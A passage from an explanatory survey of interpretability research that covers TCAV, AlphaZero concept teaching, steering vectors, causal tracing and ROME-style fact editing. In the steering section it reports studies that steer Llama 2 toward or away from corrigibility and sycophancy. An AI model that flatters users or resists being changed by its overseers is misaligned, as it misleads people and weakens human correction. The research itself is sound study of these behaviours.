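A rival method identified the right feature for all 16. It used an image generator to increase one feature of a mole at a time and measured how the classifier's score changed. The generator was imprecise, and increasing pigmentation changed another feature, a blue-whitish veil, even more. But the method's results were much more consistent than TCAV's when the team retrained the same kind of network from a different random start (an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.32). Both methods also reported effects for a classifier trained on shuffled labels, which had learned nothing reliable about melanoma. TCAV's largest effect for this classifier was 83% as large as the typical figure for real melanoma classifiers. The rival method's was 47% as large, after adjusting for the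 scale of the classifiers' outputs.

Researchers are still trying to fix TCAV. *ICON decomposition* (2026) proposes auditing several concepts together, because the score for a single concept otherwise includes the contribution of correlated concepts. *α-TCAV* (2026) offers a new general framework for the method. Other researchers have replaced the linear classifier with a simpler difference between average activations, or have used CAVs to change a model's behaviour.

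### Automatic concepts, concept bottlenecks and medical use

TCAV requires someone to think of a concept and find examples of it. ACE, a method from 2019, instead cuts images of a class into patches, groups patches with similar activations, and calculates a TCAV score for each group. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to test, but a person still has to work out what each group shows. Other extensions explain single predictions. CAVLI combines TCAV with LIME, and Visual-TCAV uses integrated gradients to show where a concept appears in an image.

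Concept bottleneck models, unlike TCAV, build the concepts into the network. A melanoma classifier of this kind would first predict features such as irregular pigmentation, then make its diagnosis from those predictions alone. A doctor can see the intermediate predictions and correct them. However, developers need concept labels and usually have to train a new model, while TCAV works on an existing one. A bottleneck also doesn't guarantee that the model bases each prediction on the concept named in the label. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study in which such models sometimes predicted a concept from parts of the image far from the relevant object.

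Medical researchers still use TCAV under its own name, though much less than Grad-CAM. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, suggests that concept-based explanations remain uncommon in medical imaging because users have to supply examples of each concept. In 2025, *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* used nine sets of heart recordings to test whether a model for detecting weakly pumping hearts responded to medically recognized signs. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, from July 2026, compares TCAV with other explanations of a skin-lesion classifier, but on only 40 test images.

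*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, also from 2025, reports a clear result that is hard to interpret. With all 20 pairs of example sets, the concept "polyp" had a TCAV score of 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones. The concept "instrument" was not significant, as expected, since instruments appeared in both groups. But every abnormal image contained a polyp and no normal image did, so the score can't separate polyps from other differences between the two groups.

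### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A system that plays chess better than any human may have concepts that people have no examples of. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that AlphaZero's activations corresponded to many human chess concepts, although it had learned only by playing against itself. But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that human concepts matched the early layers of another strong chess model better than its later ones. Concepts such as control of the centre could be recovered with up to 85% accuracy from early layers, but only 50% to 65% from deeper ones. The deeper layers may represent concepts that people don't use, or they may discard information that isn't needed to choose a move.

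In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts without using human examples and tried to teach the concepts to people. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, was part of the team.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with weaker ones from the same search. They looked for a vector v that involved few neurons and satisfied

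v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the weaker continuation. Like a CAV, v separates two sets of activations, but here AlphaZero's own preferences determine the sets.

This produced far too many candidates, including familiar ideas and vectors that applied to only one position. The researchers filtered them in three ways:

- To favour advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart in chess rating, disagreed about the best move.
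- To check that a concept was teachable, they trained a much earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and tested that version on new ones. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- To check that a concept was new, they tested whether patterns of activation from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

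Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a study. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
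|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small weakness in front of the enemy king, then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had moved it to directly. The weakness later made it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen for a lasting advantage.

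All four players improved, but the study doesn't show that they learned those particular concepts. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the players may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general. A comparison group studying random AlphaZero positions could have tested the second explanation, but the researchers made that comparison only with the AI student. They call the study a proof of concept. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Kim now focuses on transferring knowledge from networks to people, but science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably want to be able to explain what they had learned.

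## From concept activation vectors to steering and reading directions

Language model researchers now use directions like TCAV's in two other ways. They read a direction to detect whether a concept is present in a text, and they add it to the model's activations to change what the model writes. A direction added this way is called a steering vector.

### One direction, three uses

Let h be a layer's activations, v the direction for a concept, and score(h) the output that the rest of the network computes from h.

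- TCAV calculates the sensitivity, ∇score(h) · v.
- Reading calculates the projection, h · v.
- Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

In the earlier zebra example, the CAV for stripes was (0.6, 0.8), and the first image had activations (3, 1) and a zebra score of 6. The image's reading along the CAV is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Its sensitivity is 1.8, so a step of length 2 along the CAV should raise the score by 3.6, to 9.6. Steering takes that step and moves the activations to (4.2, 2.6), where the zebra score is 3 × 3.2 − 2 × 0.6 = 8.4. The prediction was too high because the second activation lowers the score once it passes 2.

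TCAV's sensitivity is therefore the effect of steering by a very small amount, and Kim and colleagues defined it as the limit when that amount approaches zero. TCAV doesn't involve moving the activations a long way and looking at the new output, as steering does. Kim and colleagues also used CAVs for reading. To check that a CAV matched its label, they sorted new pictures by how closely their activations pointed in its direction. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties.

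### Three recipes for language models

Three papers set the pattern for reading and steering language models. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a broader set of tools for reading and controlling models. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) extended activation addition to large sets of examples, a method known as CAA.

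| Method | Examples it compares | How it finds the direction | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Images of a concept and random images | Trains a linear classifier and takes the direction at right angles to its boundary | Measuring sensitivity |
| Activation addition | One pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate" | Subtracts one set of activations from the other | Steering |
| Representation engineering | Usually 5 to 128 texts | Pairs up activations and takes the direction along which their differences vary most | Reading and steering |
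| CAA | Hundreds of questions, each with two opposite answers | Averages the differences in activations | Steering |

A steering vector made from a single pair of prompts can have a large effect on what a model writes about. Turner and colleagues made one from the word "weddings" and an empty prompt, then added it to the activations of GPT-2 XL. At the best layer, over 90% of the model's texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Changing the tone of a text was harder. When another model, OPT, continued negative film reviews, steering raised the share of positive continuations from 44.5% to 56.4%, but it also more than doubled a measure of how unnatural the text was.

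CAA reduces the noise by averaging over many pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers, "A" and "B", so most of what the two texts have in common cancels out:

v = (1/n) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations at the answer letter, and n is the number of pairs. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, including corrigibility, or willingness to let people change the model. In the 13-billion-parameter version, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was harder to control. Subtracting its vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding the vector also lowered the probability, to 0.60.

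Zou and colleagues put more emphasis on reading. They asked a model how truthful various statements were, recorded its activations and extracted a direction from them. They tested the direction on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Choosing the answer to which Llama 2 70B Chat assigned the highest probability as text gave 29.9% accuracy, while choosing the answer with the highest truthfulness reading gave 66% to 70%. But asking the model how truthful each answer was gave 59.2%, so much of the improvement came from asking about truthfulness, without reading the activations.

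Zou and colleagues also warned that a direction can be good for reading and bad for steering. Like a linear probe, a reading doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Besides steering, one can test this by removing the direction:

h ← h − (h · v / ‖v‖²)v

For the zebra image, this subtracts 2.6 times the CAV, which lowers the reading to 0 and the zebra score from 6 to 1.32.

### Did steering descend from TCAV?

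TCAV resembles steering, but the papers' citations only partly support calling it an unacknowledged ancestor. Two more recent papers help show how researchers now describe the history. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) presents a software toolkit for steering, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to remove unwanted content from steering vectors.

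| Work | Does it cite TCAV? | Earlier work it credits |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | No | Word vectors, directions in image generators, earlier steering of language models |
| Zou and colleagues | Yes | Word vectors, network dissection, linear probes, image generators, activation addition |
| Panickssery and colleagues | No | Activation addition, representation engineering, other steering methods from 2023 |
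| Siddique and colleagues | Not in its history of steering | Earlier steering of language models, a 2016 study of bias in word vectors |
| Xenos and colleagues | Not in its review of related work | Steering papers from 2022 onwards, statistical methods from 1901 and 1936 |

Zou and colleagues list TCAV among earlier studies, mostly of vision models, that represented concepts as directions. Turner and colleagues don't cite TCAV, but they do cite a later paper on editing facts that Been Kim co-wrote. The term "concept activation vector" is still used in work on steering language models. For example, *SteerVLM* (2025) cites a paper called *Controlling large language models through concept activation vectors*.

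The papers that omit TCAV may build on other earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe, for example, trace steering vectors to the "king" and "queen" arithmetic with word vectors. In 2016, researchers working on image generators found a direction that corresponded to smiles. In 2020, the Plug and Play Language Model used a classifier for each desired attribute, such as positive sentiment, to adjust a language model's activations as it generated text.

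The closest predecessor is *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022), which Turner and colleagues cite for the term "steering vector". Subramani and colleagues used gradients to search for a vector that would make a small GPT-2 write a particular sentence. When they added the vector in the middle layers, the model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly. They then found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp reviews and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Adding 1.5 times the difference turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty". CAA also subtracts averages, but it averages activations, so it doesn't need a separate search for each sentence.

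Kim and colleagues credit word vectors and image generators too, so TCAV and steering draw on some of the same earlier work. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas co-wrote both the TCAV paper and a 2023 paper on inference-time intervention, which steers a model toward truthful answers. Ideas from TCAV may have reached steering through them, but Turner and colleagues say inference-time intervention was developed independently of their own method.

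The evidence suggests that TCAV and steering more likely drew on the same earlier work than that steering developed from TCAV. This isn't certain, because researchers can develop similar methods independently, and they may have read an earlier paper without citing it.

### Why a good classifier can steer badly

TCAV trains a classifier to find the direction that best separates two groups of activations, while CAA uses the difference between the groups' averages. These directions can differ, which matters for steering.

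Suppose that one activation, a, rises with both the happiness and the informality of a text, while another, b, rises only with informality. Happy texts average 1 unit higher than sad ones on a, and the two groups are equally informal on average, so their means differ by (1, 0). Within each group, both activations have a variance of 1, and because informality affects both, their correlation is 0.8. If the activations follow bell curves, the best linear classifier points along

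Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) = (1, −0.8)/0.36

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two means and Σ is the covariance matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Only the direction matters, so we can ignore the 0.36.

The classifier subtracts 0.8b to cancel the part of a that comes from informality. With groups of equal size, a alone classifies 69% of texts correctly, and a − 0.8b classifies 80%. But adding (1, −0.8) to the activations of a sad text also lowers b, so the text becomes more formal as well as happier. The difference in means, (1, 0), is a better steering vector because it leaves b unchanged, although it classifies less accurately.

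The same problem can make TCAV give a wrong answer. If the output depends only on formality, its gradient might be (0, −1). Using (1, −0.8) as the CAV for happiness gives a sensitivity of 0.8, so happiness seems to matter. Using the difference in means instead gives the correct sensitivity of 0.

Inference-time intervention uses linear probes to choose which attention heads to change, but it moves their activations along the difference in means. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) reports that the inference-time intervention work found that probe directions steered truthfulness significantly worse than differences in activations.

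*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) applied both tools to LLaVA-Next, a language model that also accepts images. Linear probes identified what an image showed about as well as dedicated image classifiers. To test whether the model used this information, the team steered it with the difference between the average activations for two classes of image. When they showed the model a picture of hay bales and steered it toward "pizza", it described a picnic, switching to food but keeping the outdoor setting. Directions derived from class names instead of images worked no better than random ones, so a direction that represents a concept in text may not represent it in pictures.

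Differences in means have their own weakness because they include everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. If the happy texts were also more informal, the vector would make the output more informal too. Xenos and colleagues demonstrated this with ten concepts by taking about 90% of the training examples from a single cluster of topics. The resulting vectors pointed mostly along the direction for the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.849), and their steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The team's method keeps only directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. It scored 0.543 on the same skewed data, close to the 0.583 they got by using topic labels to remove the unwanted direction.

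CAA's paired questions provide some protection because both texts in a pair are about the same topic. But the evidence doesn't show that simple averages always steer best. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) builds on earlier results in which directions from models trained on labelled examples steered better than directions found without labels.

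### Steering compared with simply asking

A user can often get the same effect by writing an instruction in the prompt. *AxBench* (2025) made this comparison easier by giving researchers a common test, in which a model has to work a given concept into its answer to an instruction. A judge, usually another language model, rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and reads fluently (f). The score is the harmonic mean:

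score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three ratings makes the score 0. A steering vector therefore can't score well by making the model repeat the concept over and over.

Xenos and colleagues used AxBench and three other tests to compare steering with a short instruction such as "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses." They got these results for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

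| Method | AxBench (0–2) | Truthfulness (0–100) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Representation engineering | 0.44 | 79.9 | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| CAA | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Xenos and colleagues' method | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

On AxBench, the instruction did more than twice as well as CAA and beat the new method. On the other tests, CAA did better than the instruction. This pattern depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction was much better than CAA at producing emotions (74.3 against 58.6). The comparison favours steering in one respect, because the researchers tuned the steering strength for each concept but used only a short, simple instruction.

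The researchers, some of whom work at the company Tavus, also tested the method in longer conversations, where the effect of steering can drift. Over 20 turns, their vectors kept a combined concept and fluency score of 80% and eventually matched a system prompt, an instruction that stays in force throughout a conversation.

Steering can also appear to beat prompting because the steered model refuses the task. Siddique and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to write about stereotypes and had GPT-4o rate the results from 1 (least stereotypical) to 10. For race, the average rating was 7.1 with no intervention, 5.0 with a request to be fair and 2.2 with a steering vector. But in the example they print, the steered model refuses to write the requested story. A refusal contains few stereotypes, so the rating doesn't show whether the vector removed the stereotype or made the model less willing to answer.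 A test like AxBench would penalise an answer that ignores the instruction.

In AxBench's best-known result, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) steered worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was partly because of how researchers had chosen and labelled the features. When they used labelled examples to do both, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of additional weights. This makes SAEs look much better as steering tools, but it requires labelled examples, and part of the appeal of SAEs was that they could find features without any.

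### Why steering works for some concepts and not others

A steering vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs, or even the opposite of the intended effect. Braun (2025) investigated why in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat. CAA worked more reliably when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector, and when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. If the differences point in many directions, their average represents none of them well. Researchers can measure both properties before steering the model to see whether a vector may not work. Braun suggests that the unreliable cases involve behaviours that a single straight direction can't represent well.

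CAA also adds the same vector regardless of how strongly the model already shows the behaviour. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the result therefore doesn't depend on the strength setting alone. If two prompts start with readings of 0 and 2.6 along a vector of length 1, steering with a strength of 2 raises the readings to 2 and 4.6. The same setting could have too little effect on the response to the first prompt and make the response to the second incoherent.

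The success of steering can depend as much on small technical choices as on the concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B toward 512 concepts, including fears, moods and kinds of expertise. They recorded activations at one of four formatting tokens that ended every prompt. They could steer toward between 9.3% and 74.5% of the fears, depending on which token they used. The best token for fears was the worst for moods. Someone who had tried only the least effective token for fears might have concluded that the model had no usable direction for most of them.

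They choose the token at each layer that attends most to the words introducing the concept. This raised the overall success rate to 78.2%, from 49.3% with the token used in earlier work. Changing the training labels and the choice of layers as well raised it to about 95%. These results show that many earlier failures came from the way researchers extracted the vector, although a success rate for each concept doesn't measure how often steering fails on individual prompts.

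A vector can also capture the format of its examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied vectors built from the outputs of attention heads that strongly affected a model's answers. For the same concept, such as "opposite", the vector from open-ended questions was nearly at right angles to the one from multiple-choice questions. They also tried to make Llama 3.1 70B give the opposite of "salty". The vector from open-ended English questions made "sweet" 56 percentage points more likely. The one from French questions favoured French words, and the one from multiple-choice questions mainly made an opening bracket more likely.

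The team also built vectors from heads that represented a concept similarly in every format. These vectors made "sweet" 35 to 54 points more likely in all three cases. Across the wider set of concepts, they were more consistent than the first kind when the format changed, but usually had a weaker effect when it stayed the same. The two kinds of vector came from almost entirely different heads, so the heads that represent a concept most consistently aren't necessarily the ones that most influence the model's answers.

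## Causal tracing and the editing of facts in language models

Model editing rewrites some of a model's weights, so the model gives a new answer from then on, whereas steering changes only its activations while it runs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact, and ROME (rank-one model editing) to then change it. Later experiments showed that ROME works about as well without causal tracing.

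### Restoring one state at a time

Causal tracing uses the clean, corrupted and restored runs of activation patching on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, which is enough to obscure the subject and make "Seattle" much less likely. Each restored run brings back the clean state at one token and one layer.

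The indirect effect of that state is

IE = P(Seattle | noise, state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 with noise and 0.4 after restoring one state. The noise lowered the probability by 0.8, and restoring the state raised it by 0.3, which is that state's indirect effect. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where the answer can be recovered.

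Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the last layers at the final token recovered much of this loss, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. More surprisingly, restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also raised the probability, by 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring the MLP outputs in this area recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

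Meng and colleagues then tested whether the MLP layers were responsible. They restored a state at the subject's last token but froze the MLP layers at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention modules did not produce this pattern. They concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the information to the final token of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

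### ROME's rank-one edit

An MLP layer ends by multiplying its hidden activations by a matrix W and adding the result to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which the hidden activations are a key k and the output v = Wk is the value stored under that key.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the key k\* by averaging the hidden values at the end of "Space Needle" over 50 short random texts that precede the name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output. A penalty discourages values that would change what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. The edited matrix is

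W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text. It reduces the edit's effect along the directions that ordinary text uses most. The added matrix is a single column times a single row, which is what "rank one" means.

Suppose a key has only two numbers, (a, b), and W turns it into (3a + b, 2b). The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), so its value is (3, 0), which stands for Seattle. We want the value to be (1, 4), which stands for Paris. The difference is (−2, 4). If C is the identity matrix, it has no effect, and ROME adds (−2a, 4a) to the layer's output. The layer now computes (a + b, 4a + 2b).

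| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the Space Needle | (3, 0) | (1, 4) |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly overlapping | (2.6, 1.6) | (1.4, 4) |

The key at right angles keeps its value, but the overlapping key receives 60% of the change. ROME can therefore edit one subject without affecting others only if their keys are different enough.

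To test this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 edits that replace a true fact with a false one. An edit succeeds if the model finds the new answer more likely than the old one. It should also work when the prompt is paraphrased, and it should leave similar subjects alone. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each applied separately:

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects still correct |
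|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's texts with those from the second kind of fine-tuning and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

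ROME also worked best, on average, in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. The team took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

### Tracing didn't show where to edit

Tracing and editing results can agree on average even if tracing reveals nothing about where to edit a particular fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared the two one fact at a time.

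They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. For many facts, the strongest effects were outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT make their edits. Some were in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The team then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and measured success as

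rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is 0.75.

If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should have been the easiest to change there. Instead, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers also calculated R², the share of the variation in rewrite scores that each factor could explain:

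| Factor | R² |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer the team tested except the last. Much of the 0.947 therefore probably reflects failure at that one layer, and the high scores elsewhere left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing was just as uninformative when the team scored the edits on paraphrases or similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or a second dataset.

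They also tried editing tasks closer to tracing, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in editing success. The relationship was clearest in a task they called fact forcing, which adds the same noise to the subject as causal tracing does, then changes the weights until the model gives the correct answer anyway. With fine-tuning, tracing explained about 3% more of the variation in this task, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments. This increase was statistically significant, but always choosing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results.

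These experiments refute the idea that a fact's tracing map shows which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and ROME works better at that token than at others. In their view, tracing finds where a model's activations carry a fact, which is not necessarily where an edit would best change the answer. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, which fits this explanation fairly well, although edits also worked outside the middle layers.

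Some researchers now skip causal tracing when choosing which layer to edit. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing can change a model's moral judgements, applies ROME at the default layer in a software toolkit.

### Finding the lookup instead of the output

Hase and colleagues tested only some ways of locating facts, and others may be more useful. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) looked for the layers where a model retrieves a fact, rather than those with the largest effect on its answer. The experiments used Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and facts about which sport an athlete plays.

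The team trained linear probes to read the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They selected the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, since the model was apparently looking up the sport there. They fine-tuned only those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole model and, separately, a similar number of weights chosen by causal tracing.

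All of these edits used prompts of the form "[athlete] plays the sport of". Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other methods by more than 40% at getting the model to choose the new answer.

The researchers also tested whether the edits had removed the old facts. They retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes found that early layers of the models edited with causal tracing still represented the original sport almost perfectly, which may explain the difference. Those edits had mostly changed how later parts of the model turned that information into an answer.

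These results support a limited defence of localization. They agree with Hase and colleagues' finding that editing the layers chosen by causal tracing was often no better than updating the whole model, but they show that a more detailed account of the mechanism can help. The relearning result comes from one task. On CounterFact, the facts were so hard to relearn after any kind of edit that the test could not separate the methods. When the team changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf, most choices of layer worked about equally well. Finding the lookup layers also took manual analysis, and the probes need facts with only a few possible answers. The team had to use a different procedure for CounterFact.

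### Doubts about "knowledge neurons"

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues claimed to locate facts even more precisely. They used integrated gradients to trace a single fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, to between two and five MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar and found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those".

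Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely. That word can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect word frequencies and not just a rule of grammar. Suppressing the neurons also had a limited effect, changing at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect word across four tests of agreement. Niu and colleagues cite similar problems with facts, where edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

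They had doubts about ROME too. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada and Rome as the capital of Italy. After they edited the model to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They also repeated causal tracing on grammar and found no clear division between early MLP layers and late attention. Many individual facts lacked this division as well.

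Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use, not knowledge. This is partly a disagreement about what counts as knowledge. Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME edits work in only one direction, because the model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the reverse. A model can store an association in its MLP layers without being able to reverse it. But changing "a fact" should mean more than changing how the model completes certain sentences.

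### Ripple effects and realistic tests

Changing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it, which researchers call ripple effects. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits carried over to about 90% of paraphrases but only about 50% of such consequences.

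Even the direct results looked much worse under ordinary conditions. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to correct a model's wrong answers with six editing methods. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

The usual tests inflated the scores in two main ways. They used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words of an answer while it predicts the next one. A model that gets the first word of "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" wrong can still get credit for the others. The tests also cut off the model's output at the length of the correct answer, so they ignored any errors after that point. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model repeated Röntgen's name over and over. For ROME on Llama 3 8B, with instructions in the prompt, removing teacher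 forcing lowered the score from 93.0% to 85.1%. In a separate comparison, letting the model's output end on its own lowered the score from 78.3% to 55.6%.

The damage was far greater when the team made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
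|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100.0% |

GRACE stores its edits in a separate module, which protects the original model but worked badly for new answers. MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once. It did better when the team entered all 1,000 facts in a single batch, but no method in the batch experiments reached 30%. Keeping a model up to date requires adding facts as they change, so sequential edits are the more relevant test.

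### AlphaEdit

Each ROME edit slightly changes the values of overlapping keys, and these errors accumulate. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this by restricting edits to directions that a sample of existing facts doesn't use. They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀, then calculate a projection P that removes any part of an edit Δ that would affect them:

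(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In practice, almost no direction is completely unused, so P keeps those in which the sampled keys vary very little.

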